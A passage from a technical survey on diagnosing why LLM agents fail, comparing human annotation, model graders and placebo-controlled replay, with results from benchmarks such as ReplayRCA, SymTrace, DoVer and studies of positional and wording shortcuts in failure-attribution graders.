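Shah's point-of-commitment rule selects the latest step whose redrawing has an effect statistically distinguishable from zero. In the refund run this is step 7, the payment. The rule finds the agent's last chance to save the run, so it matches definitions based on when failure becomes inevitable, not those based on the earliest error. The selected step also depends on the number of continuations. With five continuations from step 7, the agent would fail all of them about 24% of the time, and the rule would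 then select an earlier step.

An evaluator can also subtract each of these success rates from the one before it to get the loss at each step, which is what Shen and colleagues measured. Both approaches miss habitual mistakes, because the agent repeats them when the run is replayed. *Before the Fall* addresses this by comparing the chance of failure from a point within the run with the chance of failure from the start. If the agent fails just as often from the start, the evaluator should suspect that the agent cannot do the task with the tools provided, rather than look for the step where it went wrong.

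Redrawing one step at a time is also misleading when two errors cause a failure only in combination. Shah built a synthetic test in which the run fails only if two steps both go wrong. The test's published total implies that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the failure rate falls from 100% to 9%, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second step lowers it to 30%, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, although redrawing both steps can lower the failure rate by only 0.91.

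The Shapley value, which averages each step's effect over every order of adding the steps, divides the credit without counting any of it twice. Here the evaluator keeps some of the recorded actions and redraws the others. Keeping the first error raises the failure rate from 9% to 30% if the second step is redrawn, and from 30% to 100% if the second error stays. The first step's credit is therefore

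(0.30 − 0.09)/2 + (1 − 0.30)/2 = 0.455

The second step gets the same credit. Shah's program, which estimates these values from random orders, gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step almost nothing.

This test confirms that the program calculates correctly when the causes are known, but not that it works on real failures. In a real run, keeping a later action after redrawing an earlier one may make no sense. If the agent opens a different order at step 3, the recorded click at step 4 may target a button that is no longer there.

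### ReplayRCA and the placebo replay

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use replay to score graders. A grader reads a failed run, picks one step and proposes one replacement action. The benchmark carries out this action in place of the original and lets the agent continue five times. It also runs five placebo replays, in which the agent's original action is repeated at the same step before the agent continues. The score, called causal repair, is

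ρ(t, a′) = (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

Here a′ is the replacement action, aₜ is the original, Yⱼ is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 if it fails, and k is 5. If the agent succeeds in four of five continuations after the correction and one of five after the placebo, causal repair is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, or +60 points. Subtracting the placebo's success rate removes credit for recoveries that would have happened without the correction.

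The runs come from OpsWorld, a simulated back office for an online retailer. Its tasks resemble the refund example. In one type, the agent must find the current compensation policy among outdated documents, deduct earlier refunds and pay the exact amount. Graders know that the run failed but not why. They cannot use their replacement action to send the agent advice, because the benchmark discards or shortens any free text in it.

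Thirteen models diagnosed the same 62 failures, which had 66 steps on average. These are some of the results:

| Grader | Causal repair | 95% interval | Failures repaired in all five continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 (highest) | +51.3 | +40 to +63 | 27 |
| Kimi K3 | +48.4 | +38 to +59 | 23 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +35 to +55 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +42.9 | +32 to +54 | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +36.1 | +26 to +47 | 15 |
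| Claude Haiku 5.5 (lowest) | +32.3 | +22 to +43 | 14 |
| Random step, action unchanged | −0.6 | −2 to 0 | 3 |

The last row shows why the placebo matters. When Canale and Soulis replayed a random step without changing anything, the agent succeeded in 27.7% of continuations. Without a placebo, a grader could pick steps at random, correct nothing and seem to repair more than a quarter of the failures. The same failures recovered in only 3.5% of continuations when the agent restarted just before its first irreversible action. An earlier restart gives the agent more chances to read a document it missed, which may explain part of the difference.

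The ranking of the graders is much less certain than the value of the placebo. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Canale and Soulis estimate that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take about 84 failures, and a 5-point difference about 337. The Claude models also ran below their maximum reasoning effort. When Claude Haiku 5.5 ran at maximum effort, its score rose from +32.3 to +47.4, which would have put it fourth.

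Five of the failures resisted every correction by every grader. Some probably contained several independent mistakes, which a single action could not fix.

In a second test, five models watched runs as they happened, without knowing whether the run would fail, and could replace one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it diagnosed the 62 failures afterwards but only +30.6 when it had to prevent them. It often intervened early by making the agent read something, and the agent could still make its mistake later. The other three models that took both tests showed no significant difference between them. A model that diagnoses failures well afterwards may not intervene at the right time, so a developer who wants one to supervise live agents should test it in that role.

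### A refund with two diagnoses

Canale and Soulis describe one run on which the graders disagreed sharply. An agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued refunds at steps 39 to 42, emailed the customer at step 43 and finished at step 44. The only failure the checker reported was a missing or incomplete email.

| Step and correction | Graders | Successes after correction | Successes after placebo | Causal repair |
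|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43: send a better email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| 43: send a better email | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| 34: look up a particular order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 34: look up a different order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| 42: change a refund from €2.66 to €12.26 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The grader that chose step 42 was only one step away from the most successful diagnosis, but its correction changed the €2.66 refund, which was evidently right because the checker had not objected to it. The agent could not undo this error, and every continuation failed. The placebo at step 42 did better because it repeated the correct refund and then let the agent write its email again, whereas the placebo at step 43 repeated the faulty email.

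These two diagnoses would have counted as equally good under a tolerance window of one step. Without the placebo, the harmful correction would have scored zero, the same as a correction that made no difference.

Five continuations give only a rough estimate for a single run. The 95% interval is about 57% to 100% for five successes out of five, and about 4% to 62% for one out of five. Fisher's exact test comparing the two counts gives a p-value of about 0.05, which is borderline. The evidence for the email correction is stronger because seven graders proposed similar emails and all 35 continuations succeeded. The main uncertainty is in the placebo. For the harmful refund, the p-value is about 0.17, so the −60 is convincing mainly because we can see how the correction broke the run.

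Averages over many runs are more stable. Using one continuation per correction and placebo instead of five would have changed a grader's overall score by 3.2 points on average. An evaluator comparing graders should therefore add more failures to the comparison before adding continuations, while one diagnosing a particular run needs more than five continuations. The graders' answers also vary. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures twice, its overall scores differed by 3.5 points, but its scores on individual failures differed by an average of 21 points.

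### How other methods treat lucky recoveries

Four earlier methods also rerun agents to find or repair errors. They differ most in how they rule out recoveries that the correction did not cause.

| Method | Change | What counts as success | Control for lucky recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer | A corrected action at each step in turn | The first correction that makes the run pass | None described |
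| CausalFlow | Three corrected versions of each step | Any of the three makes the run pass | None described |
| REFLECT | A repair message at a suspected step | The outcome changes | Placebo and wrong-step replays |
| SymTrace | A repair instruction at a suspected step | The run passes after one attempt | Replays from random and final steps |
| ReplayRCA | One replacement action | A higher success rate over five continuations | Placebo at the same step, subtracted from every score |

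*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses replay to label training data. A language model that knows the correct answer goes through a failed run from the beginning and proposes a small correction at each step. The system reruns the remaining steps after each correction, and the first step whose correction leads to success becomes the label. This follows the Who&When definition closely, but the published algorithm runs only one continuation per step and has no placebo. If an agent had a 20% chance of recovering after any restart, the search would have an 89% chance of stopping at one of the first ten steps even if all ten were sound.

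AgenTracer also creates failures by corrupting a step in a successful run, so the faulty step is known. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter grader on more than 2,000 runs of both kinds. Without being given the correct answer, it found the human-labelled step in 37.3% of the short runs in Who&When and 20.7% of the long ones. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, had similar scores of 38.8% and 19.0%. Labels from replay can therefore be useful for training even if some are wrong.

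*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar et al., 2026) holds a step responsible if any of three proposed corrections leads to success. Three attempts make a lucky recovery more likely. If each has the same 20% chance of recovery, at least one would succeed 49% of the time. CausalFlow repaired 42.7% of 1,299 failures in mathematics, programming and web research, but without a placebo we can't tell how many of these repairs depended on the correction.

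For most of these tasks, the system also did not execute the corrected run, and a language model predicted its outcome instead. People checked 30 predicted repairs on each of two web benchmarks and confirmed about 91% and 86% of them. The model that wrote the corrections could also see the correct answer, although it was instructed not to use it directly. Hiding the answer lowered the repair rate by 21 percentage points on one of the web benchmarks, where the main experiment had repaired only 21.9% of failures. Hiding it did not lower the repair rate on programming tasks, which have executable tests.

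The system in *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) picks a suspected step and replays the run with a repair written for that diagnosis. If the outcome changes, it uses the difference between the two runs to revise its choice of step. On all four benchmarks tested, it located errors more accurately than other methods using the same grader model. The controls include a placebo and a repair applied at the wrong step, which help show whether the location matters or whether any helpful message would work as well.

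SymTrace, the system in Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, was built to separate repair from luck. It restarts a team of agents and supplies the recorded model and tool responses up to the chosen step, so that the earlier part of the run stays the same. The researchers tested it on 536 failed web tasks from three multi-agent systems:

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
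|---|---|---|
| Repair instruction at a suspected step | 1 | 20.15% |
| Complete rerun without guidance | 3 | 6.90% |
| Complete rerun after the agents reflect on their answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Complete rerun with a critic's advice | 3 | 3.73% |
| Replay from a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Replay from the last step | 1 | 1.31% |

Reflection and criticism did no better than trying again. Adding a repair instruction at a suspected step did much better, but the gain could have come from the choice of step, the advice, or both. A placebo replay from the same step, without the advice, would have shown how much each contributed.

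A successful run can also fail by chance when it is rerun. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. A single rerun is therefore weak evidence, whether it succeeds or fails.

The rate of lucky recovery varies greatly between experiments. Three complete reruns repaired 6.9% of SymTrace's failures, while restarting from a random step succeeded in 27.7% of continuations in ReplayRCA. The tasks, agents and starting points differ, so evaluators can't use another study's recovery rate and need to run the placebo on their own failures, at the step they are testing.

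### Restoring the run

Replay is valid only if the agent continues from the earlier state. OpsWorld makes this easy because its tools always give the same result for the same state and input. Before each replay, the benchmark repeats every recorded action and confirms that every observation matches the original exactly.

Saving a copy of the environment may not be enough to replay a run accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested copies of 24 states in an environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. All the copies passed a check that their saved contents were identical. But when the researchers continued from them with a fixed program in place of an agent, the results differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when they failed 20% of the time. The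 copies had not saved the position of the random number generator that decided when tools failed, and saving it removed every difference.

The restored copies all matched one another, so an evaluator had to compare one with the original continuation to find the problem. The final outcomes did not differ in this experiment, which used a fixed program, but an agent might have reacted differently to an unexpected tool failure.

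Replay is also difficult when tools affect the outside world. Repeating a payment may send the money again, and restarting the run can't unsend an email. Shah excludes real tools of this kind and uses simulated ones. Reading a live website can also give different results on replay. In one SymTrace replay, a request to Wikipedia that had originally succeeded returned an error for too many requests. Feeding the agent recorded responses avoids this problem before the changed step, but afterwards the agent may make requests that aren't in the log.

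Language models are another source of variation. A hosted model can give different answers to the same input even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness, because the other requests the server is processing can cause small numerical differences. Shah found that a local model with a fixed random seed and no other requests repeated its answers exactly. Replay is still possible with hosted models, since a fair comparison needs the same probabilities in both sets of continuations rather than identical answers. But evaluators should run the corrected and placebo continuations at about the same time, in case the provider updates the model between them.

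### Coverage and cost

Many failures are unsuitable for ReplayRCA's test. The agents made 792 first attempts at OpsWorld tasks, and 124 ended in what Canale and Soulis call a clean failure, which excludes technical errors and runs that hit the step limit. In 46 of these, the agent succeeded on both retries. Another 16 recovered too often when restarted just before their first irreversible action. That left 62 suitable failures, half of the clean ones.

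Dropping the other half is reasonable for comparing graders, since a correction can't help much when the agent usually recovers anyway. It is a problem for estimating the share of failures at each stage, because occasional mistakes may come from different stages than persistent ones. Shen and colleagues selected failures from tasks that the agent sometimes passed, so their results describe almost the opposite kind of failure from ReplayRCA's.

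Persistent failures also become rarer as agents improve. Qwen 3.8 Flash, the strongest agent Canale and Soulis used, made 210 attempts at compensation tasks. It failed repeatedly on only three tasks, and none of these failures was stable enough to include.

Replaying every step takes a lot of computation. An average ReplayRCA failure has 66 steps, so testing each one five times takes 330 continuations, and placebos for all of them take another 330. The 49 remaining failures in the earlier 100-task example would take 32,340 continuations if those runs also averaged 66 steps. Testing only the step a grader names takes ten continuations per failure, or 490 in all. Late steps also take less computation to test because less of the run remains. About 60% of the graders' valid choices in ReplayRCA fell in the last quarter of the run, and continuations in the study averaged about six agent steps.

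Replay can also be worth the extra compute in training. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a coding agent by replaying up to four steps of each run with a different action and rewarding the original action according to the difference in outcome. With replay, training took 321 H100-hours instead of 188, and the pass rate was 41.7% instead of 36.4%. With equal training time, the gain was still 5 points. Each replayed step had only one continuation, which is too few to diagnose a particular run, but training combined the results of 24,000 runs.

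In an ordinary evaluation, the sensible procedure that takes the least compute is to have a grader name a few suspected steps, replay the run with each one changed, and run extra continuations for the runs where the answer would change the decision about what to fix.

### A cause or a good place to intervene

A successful replay shows that a particular change at a particular step raises the agent's chance of success, but it doesn't show that the failure began there. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making the agent read the policy or correcting the refund amount would repair the run, and ReplayRCA gives full credit for either.

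In our refund run, we could use replay to confirm that correcting step 2, 4, 6 or 7 leads to the right payment, but not to choose between the definitions that each single out one of these steps.

A correction can also work by supplying information that the agent could not have found. This is a particular risk when the model that writes the correction knows the answer. If it replaces an ordinary search with one that contains the right name, the run may succeed even though the original search was sensible. ReplayRCA limits this risk by withholding the reason for the failure and removing free text.

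A rerun sometimes passes even though the original fault remains. One SymTrace task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The original fault was that the agents never found the weather records. In one rerun they still didn't find them, but they answered 30% from general knowledge, and the checker accepted it. Evaluators should read at least some of the successful continuations to see whether the agent corrected the diagnosed fault.

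A replay that still fails is ambiguous too. The chosen step may be sound, the replacement may be poor, or a second error may be enough to cause the failure, as in the earlier example of the wrong policy and the mistyped price. An evaluator should therefore try more than one correction, and then pairs of corrections, before ruling out a step as a cause.

Editing the agent's context changes the information the agent has but doesn't undo its earlier actions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the corrected history can therefore contradict the environment. If an evaluator restores the refund run after step 7 and rewrites the context to include the current policy, the $120 is still gone. To measure the full effect of the mistaken policy, the evaluator has to start the replay before the agent acted on it.

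Replay can help identify the faulty stage if the evaluator changes only what that stage should have supplied. In the earlier example of a click beside the wrong invoice, the evaluator could not tell from the log whether the agent had misread the screen, made a wrong decision, or clicked inaccurately. The evaluator could restore the screen and first add an accurate description of the buttons, without their coordinates. If the agent then clicks correctly, the error was probably in perception. If it succeeds only when told which button to choose, planning is the more likely fault. If it still misses, and only forcing the correct click works, the problem is in tool use. The evaluator needs to compare each added message with a placebo of neutral text of about the same length, since any interruption might make the agent look at the screen again.

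## Testing whether the methods agree and whether graders take shortcuts

Annotation, grading and replay agree only partly so far. If they measured the same thing, they would usually identify the same step and rank graders in the same order. But Shen and colleagues found that an agent's chance of success often did not drop at the steps language models had labelled as first mistakes. High agreement with labels also needs checking, because on some benchmarks a grader can achieve it without diagnosing the failure.

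### Agreement between labels and repairs

Canale and Soulis ranked the 13 graders in ReplayRCA once by causal repair, the gain in the agent's success rate from a grader's correction, and once by agreement with a label. ReplayRCA has no human labels, so they used the step that the other graders chose most often as the label. GPT-6 Astra chose this consensus step in 87% of failures, ranking first by agreement but eighth by causal repair. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.43, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 would mean no relation.

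Part of this gap is probably noise. Split-half reliability, which measures how well rankings from two halves of the failures match, is only 0.47 for the causal-repair ranking. With 13 graders, a correlation of 0.43 could easily come from two noisy measurements of one ability or from two unrelated rankings. The comparison also leaves out human annotators, who might have chosen other steps.

For individual failures, corrections at the consensus step had an average causal repair of 48.1 points, compared with 30.5 points for corrections elsewhere. Agreement among graders is therefore a useful sign that correcting a step will help, although a grader that disagrees with the majority often still finds a repair.

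On average, two different graders chose the same step in 62% of failures. When Canale and Soulis sampled one grader, GPT-6 Luna, twice, it chose the same step in only 74% of failures, and in 71% when they reworded the prompt. Much of the disagreement between graders may therefore come from random variation in each grader's answers rather than from consistent differences between graders.

Canale and Soulis also made GPT-6.1 Sol change the last step of every run, but let it choose the new action. Its causal repair fell from +45.2 to +28.1 points. It kept more than half of its score, probably because some runs fail through one missing action at the end, like the run with the incomplete email. When graders chose the last step themselves, the agent then succeeded 90% of the time. Even when the last step is the right one to change, the grader still has to work out what the agent should have done,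 whereas in a test scored by labels it would only have to name the step.

### Diagnoses tested by intervention

*DoVer* reports how often a grader's diagnosis survives a test. Its system first splits a failed run into attempts, each of which begins when the agents make a new plan. GPT-4o proposes a faulty step for each attempt and rewrites either the plan or an instruction from the directing agent to another agent. The system then continues the run three times from the edited message. On three sets of web and file tasks, the researchers tested 234 diagnoses:

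| Verdict | What happened in the three continuations | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | At least two succeeded | 49 (20.9%) |
| Partly confirmed | Fewer than two succeeded, but in at least two the agents carried out the edit and advanced by about one milestone | 16 (6.8%) |
| Refuted | Fewer than two succeeded, and in at least two the agents carried out the edit without advancing that far | 46 (19.7%) |
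| Inconclusive | Anything else | 123 (52.6%) |

A language model judged whether the agents had carried out the edit and which milestones they had reached.

One refuted diagnosis attributed the failure to the web-browsing agent not finding a data file. The agent had already opened the file, and the run failed again after the agent followed an instruction to open it. Other refutations are less clear, because a continuation can also fail due to a poor correction or a second error.

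The large number of inconclusive cases is mostly due to limits on what the agents could do. In one case, the edit told the web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down only one page. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, the system solved three previously inconclusive cases. An inconclusive test can therefore reveal a missing ability, even though it doesn't show whether the original diagnosis was correct.

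Confirmed and refuted diagnoses were about equally common. The experiment had no placebo, so some of the confirmations may reflect lucky recoveries. At the 20% recovery rate assumed earlier for AgenTracer, luck alone would confirm about 24 of the 234 diagnoses. The actual number may be lower, since two other methods that gave feedback after the final answer rescued none of the 26 failed runs in one of the three sets, although neither method restarted the run midway.

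The same researchers reviewed 29 of the human labels in Who&When and considered 14 uncertain. In nine of those runs, the agents had made several attempts, each with its own possible error. In seven, they saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched 53% of the labels they considered certain and 7% of the uncertain ones, while GPT-4o matched 44% and 24%. The true difference may be smaller, because they were investigating why models disagreed with the labels and may have been quicker to doubt labels the models hadn't matched.

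Some of the disagreement came from the prompt. Numbering the steps and reminding GPT-4o of the annotators' rules raised its accuracy on the long Who&When runs from 6% to 24%. The original score partly measured whether the model could guess the rules and count the steps.

### Baselines that ignore the run

A grader's accuracy means little without knowing what a trivial rule would score. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested three rules that ignore a run's content and always attribute the failure to the first, middle or last step, respectively.

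| Failed runs | Number | Best rule | Correct | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail service, Llama 8B | 110 | Last step | 96% | 31% |
| Airline service, Llama 8B | 34 | Last step | 88% | 50% |
| Airline service, Llama 70B | 39 | Last step | 67% | 14% |
| Airline service, Qwen 7B | 47 | Last step | 15% | 11% |
| Who&When, long runs | 58 | Last step | 12% | 4% |
| Who&When, short runs | 126 | First step | 16% | 12% |

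The range of 67% to 96% comes from three sets of runs that Naagarajan and Streif generated themselves on τ-bench, although Canale and Soulis cite it as a finding about existing benchmarks. On Who&When, which other researchers labelled by hand, the best rule is right far less often.

The labelling method explains the high figures. After each step of a failed run, a program applied the actions of the reference solution to the current database to check whether they could still produce the right result. The decisive step was the first one after which they could not. In the refund run, that would be the payment at step 7. In most of the failed runs, the agent never took such a step and just gave up. For these runs, the label by convention marks the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the end.

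In a larger set of 596 failures, the program could confirm a decisive step in only 66 (11.1%). Naagarajan and Streif then scored the position rules on 38 confirmed failures. The best rule was right 44.2% of the time and a random guess 42.5%, so naming the last step no longer had an advantage. The 95% interval is wide with only 38 failures, from 29% to 61%, but it is well below the figures for the first two sets in the table.

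The share of failures with a confirmed decisive step depends heavily on the task, at 87.4% for telephone support in τ²-bench and 7.6% for a coding agent. The coding agent's share rose to 52.4% when the researchers required only that the reference repair could still be applied to the code, not that the repaired code passed its tests. A benchmark that defines the faulty step as the point of no return should report the share of failures with a confirmed decisive step, since the other failures are labeled by convention.

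A labelling convention can also make a capable grader look poor. GPT-4o tended to name an early cause. In 32 longer airline runs, it chose one of the first two steps 18 times and the labelled step only six times. When the researchers told another grader, Mistral-Small-24B, that unfinished tasks were labelled at the point where the agent gave up, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one airline set and from 5% to 31% on another. It still did not beat the last-step rule on either set.

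Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting the positional lift:

L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position rule

The best of the three rules was chosen on half of the runs and scored on the other half, so that choosing it did not inflate its score. Of ten published results on Who&When, six were clearly above that rule. AgenTracer, the grader trained partly on replay labels, was clearly above it on the short runs. On the long runs, AgenTracer's 20.7% was not distinguishable from the 12.1% for always naming the last step. GPT-4o's best result on the long runs in the 2025 tests, 12.3% with the hybrid procedure, was almost no improvement over always naming the last step.

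Always naming the second step is a stronger rule than these three, and it scores 26.0% on the short runs. StepFinder, whose scores already favour early steps, reached 29.6% there, or four or five more runs correct out of 126. Strong models prompted directly in 2026 scored 43% to 52% on half of the short runs, so position alone is unlikely to explain their results.

The same check applies to naming the responsible agent. On LongRCA, only RCTA (51.1%) beat a baseline that always names the most common role (40.3%). Zhang, Feng and colleagues report 19.0% to 27.5% for the other five methods. The baseline has a small unfair advantage because it uses role frequencies from the labels it is tested on. Even so, an evaluator who only wants to know which role usually fails would do better to tally past labels than to use any of those five methods.

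### Four tests for shortcuts

Position is only one possible shortcut. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) define a cue as any surface feature that predicts the label. They propose four tests to separate graders that use cues from graders that compare a step with the rest of the run, and apply them to three benchmarks. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, contains injected failures. AFTraj contains both injected and natural failures. Aegis, unrelated to the earlier study of the same name, has graders identify every faulty agent in a conversation.

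Injected failures are useful because the experimenter knows where the error is. Who&When Pro has 12,326 runs, of which people reviewed 100, according to Zhang, Feng and colleagues. Its developers create each error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run resume, which can leave traces of the injection.

#### Input restriction

In the first test, researchers give a simple program only part of the run and measure how often it finds the labelled step. If it succeeds without seeing the other steps, the benchmark does not require a grader to compare them.

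In one example, ALFAgent, an agent that does household tasks in a text game, is looking for a book. It has just found an empty drawer, but then reasons that "the book has been accounted for" and goes to put it on the sofa. A careful grader would check the earlier steps and see that the agent never found the book. Xu and Gao's program cannot do this because it scores each step using only the words in that step, then picks the step with the highest score.

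The program found the faulty step in all 311 ALFAgent runs and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs by smolagents, a second agent system. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found 58.8% of the ALFAgent errors. The program relied heavily on common words such as "already", "so" and "now". Deleting recurring phrases such as "repetitive loop" lowered its ALFAgent score only to 98.4%.

These are the only two of the benchmark's eight text-based agent systems that record the agent's reasoning at each step, so the 95% to 100% figure doesn't apply to injected errors in general. Across all eight, always guessing the last step or always guessing the second-to-last, whichever works better for each system, is right in 51.4% of 6,257 runs. The experiment doesn't show why the wording is revealing. It may carry traces of the inserted instruction, or the agent may state its mistake so plainly that a careful reader would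 recognise it from that step alone.

ALFAgent has a second cue. The agent stops recording its reasoning when the run resumes after the injected error, so a grader that always names the last step with recorded reasoning would be right in 310 of 311 runs.

#### Cue following

A cue can exist without graders using it, so in the second test researchers move the cue, leave the error in place and see whether the graders' answers change. Xu and Gao filled the empty reasoning fields after each ALFAgent error with plausible sentences about the task, so that the reasoning continued to the last step.

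| Grader | Original runs | Reasoning continued | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 54.7% | −4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 48.2% | −9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, before fine-tuning | 51.4% | 46.9% | −4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned (two training runs) | 99.7%, 99.7% | 64.0%, 68.8% | −35.7, −30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned (two training runs) | 100.0%, 99.7% | 2.3%, 0.6% | −97.7, −99.0 |

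The fine-tuned graders were trained on the benchmark's labels for other tasks. On the original runs, even the one with 1.5 billion parameters beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points. After the change, that grader was almost always wrong. The word-counting program, which cannot detect where the reasoning stops, lost 9.0 points on the same edited runs. So the added text alone can explain losses of about that size, but not losses of 31 to 99 points.

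The graders that had not trained on the labels seem to have used the content of the reasoning. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell by 42 to 44 points when Xu and Gao removed all the reasoning, but hardly changed when they paraphrased the reasoning at the faulty step.

Evaluators should measure how much accuracy a grader loses when the cue moves, as well as how many of its answers move with the cue, because a grader can depend on a cue without following it to its new position. At most 8.4% of the fine-tuned graders' correct answers moved to the new last step that contained reasoning. Most of the answers that turned wrong moved to other steps late in the run.

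#### Residual accuracy

The third test measures how a grader does on the runs where a cue-based program fails. Let G be the share of all runs that only the grader gets right, and L the share that only the program gets right. Then

grader's accuracy − program's accuracy = G − L

On 163 failures from AFTraj, GPT-4.1 and a word-counting program each found 82 faulty steps, so G − L is zero. But their abilities are very different, since only 36 of these steps were the same. GPT-4.1 found 46 that the program missed, which is 56.8% of the program's 81 misses.

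Residual accuracy can make a grader look better than it is if an evaluator ignores L. In 168 runs by a video-analysis agent, GPT-4.1 found 27 (60%) of the 45 errors that the last-step rule missed. But it also missed 39 errors that the rule found, so its overall accuracy was 7.1 percentage points lower than the rule's.

The test measures almost nothing on ALFAgent. The word-counting program catches every error there, so no run can show that a grader did more than read one revealing step.

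#### Aggregation

In the fourth test, researchers keep every prediction but change how they combine the results, which can reverse a ranking when the benchmark contains different kinds of failure. In AFTraj, graders read each run as it unfolds and name the faulty step when they first detect an error.

| Method | 55 natural failures | 108 injected failures | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on Qwen3-8B's activations | 30.9% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
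| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 63.9% | 60.7% |
| Word-counting program | 20.0% | 65.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.5% | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 58.2% | 38.0% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 50.9% | 26.9% | 35.0% |

The activation classifier and the word-counting program were both trained on other AFTraj runs, and both do much better on injected failures than on natural ones. The activation classifier scores highest overall but second from last on natural failures, where the prompted Qwen3-8B scores highest. Qwen3-8B leads DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-4.1 by only two runs there, so it is safer to conclude that all four prompted models beat both trained classifiers on natural failures.

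If injected failures make up a share w of the test, the classifier's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro, in percentage points, is

13.9w − 23.6(1 − w)

The classifier and DeepSeek V4 Pro tie when w is about 63%. In the released test, 66.3% of failures are injected, so the classifier comes out slightly ahead. If half were injected, DeepSeek V4 Pro would lead by almost five points. The 63% estimate has a 95% interval from 38% to 92%, so the test does not show which of the two is better overall.

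Some of this contrast could come from the type of task, because every coding failure in the test is injected and most natural failures involve agents using tools. Among the 68 failures on such agent tasks, the word-counting program's advantage on injected failures shrank from 45.7 points to 12.5, which is not distinguishable from zero. Xu and Gao therefore ran a test on 468 other failures from agent tasks. On injected failures, a program that used the words of each step scored 64.2%, compared with 44.6% for one that used only features such as position and length. On natural failures, the program that used words did slightly worse than the other, scoring 58.1% compared with 63.1%. Injected errors thus seem to have recognisable wording even within one type of task.

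Benchmarks should report results on natural failures separately, because those are the failures developers have to repair. Testing a method on runs it wasn't trained on does not rule out shortcuts if both sets of runs share a cue. *ReCast*, a trained method, reports the highest exact step accuracy on four benchmarks, including AFTraj and Who&When Pro. Its leads on Who&When, 5.7 points on short runs and 9.2 on long runs, are easier to interpret because those failures are natural.

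The mix of tasks also affects the score. Travel planning supplies 685 of the 1,140 runs in LongRCA. Reading the whole log identifies the responsible role in 26.2% of cases when every run has equal weight. The same predictions scored 48.2% when Zhang, Feng and colleagues weighted the five task sources equally.

The choice of metric can hide a difference too. On Aegis, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% on micro-F1, which combines the share of accused agents that are at fault with the share of faulty agents that the grader accuses. A rule that accuses every agent scored 49.2%. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for the rule. A developer who has to investigate each accused agent should prefer this stricter measure, or at least look at false accusations separately.

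### Choosing between annotation, grading and replay

| | Annotation | Grading | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | Complete logs, a written definition of the faulty step, and at least two independent readers for a sample | Complete logs, a capable model, and some hand-labelled natural failures to test it on | An environment that can return to an earlier state, a reliable checker, and a proposed correction |
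| Typical cost | 27 to 40 minutes per reader per run | Seconds to minutes per run, and about 17,000 to 150,000 tokens for a long run | Ten agent continuations per tested step, five of them placebos, plus the work of making runs restorable |
| Question it answers | Where did the failure begin, under the chosen definition? | Which step would an annotator probably name? | Does this change at this step make success more likely? |
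| Main errors | Readers often choose different steps, with 40% exact agreement on long runs | It misses most faulty steps in long runs, and it may have learned cues instead of diagnosis | It can credit a late repair as readily as the original error, and it mistakes luck for repair if there is no placebo |
| Failures it handles badly | Runs whose logs omit what the agent saw | Long runs, and kinds of failure absent from its test sample | Runs with live payments or emails, and failures that often disappear on a second try |

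Annotation works well for a small evaluation meant to find out why an agent fails. With a few dozen failures, people can read every run, notice problems that aren't in any existing taxonomy, and mark unclear cases as unresolved. Annotation is also the best choice when an agent has acted on real accounts or websites that nobody can restore.

Grading is useful when a developer has a large collection of runs and needs to decide which logs to read first. Before relying on a grader, the developer should compare it with the best position rule on natural failures from the same agent. If the grader was trained on injected failures, the developer should also run the cue-following test, even if the grader's benchmark score is high. If no grader clearly beats the position rule, a person can start reading at the step the rule picks out, without running a grader.

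Replay is worth the effort when the tools are simulated and the diagnosis will determine a repair that takes a lot of work. For instance, a developer who suspects that an agent ignores current policies can replay ten failed runs, make the agent open the right document in each, and compare the results with placebo replays before retraining. Replay is also the fairest way to compare graders that pick different steps, since more than one correction can receive credit. A study of where errors originate also needs human labels for the same runs.

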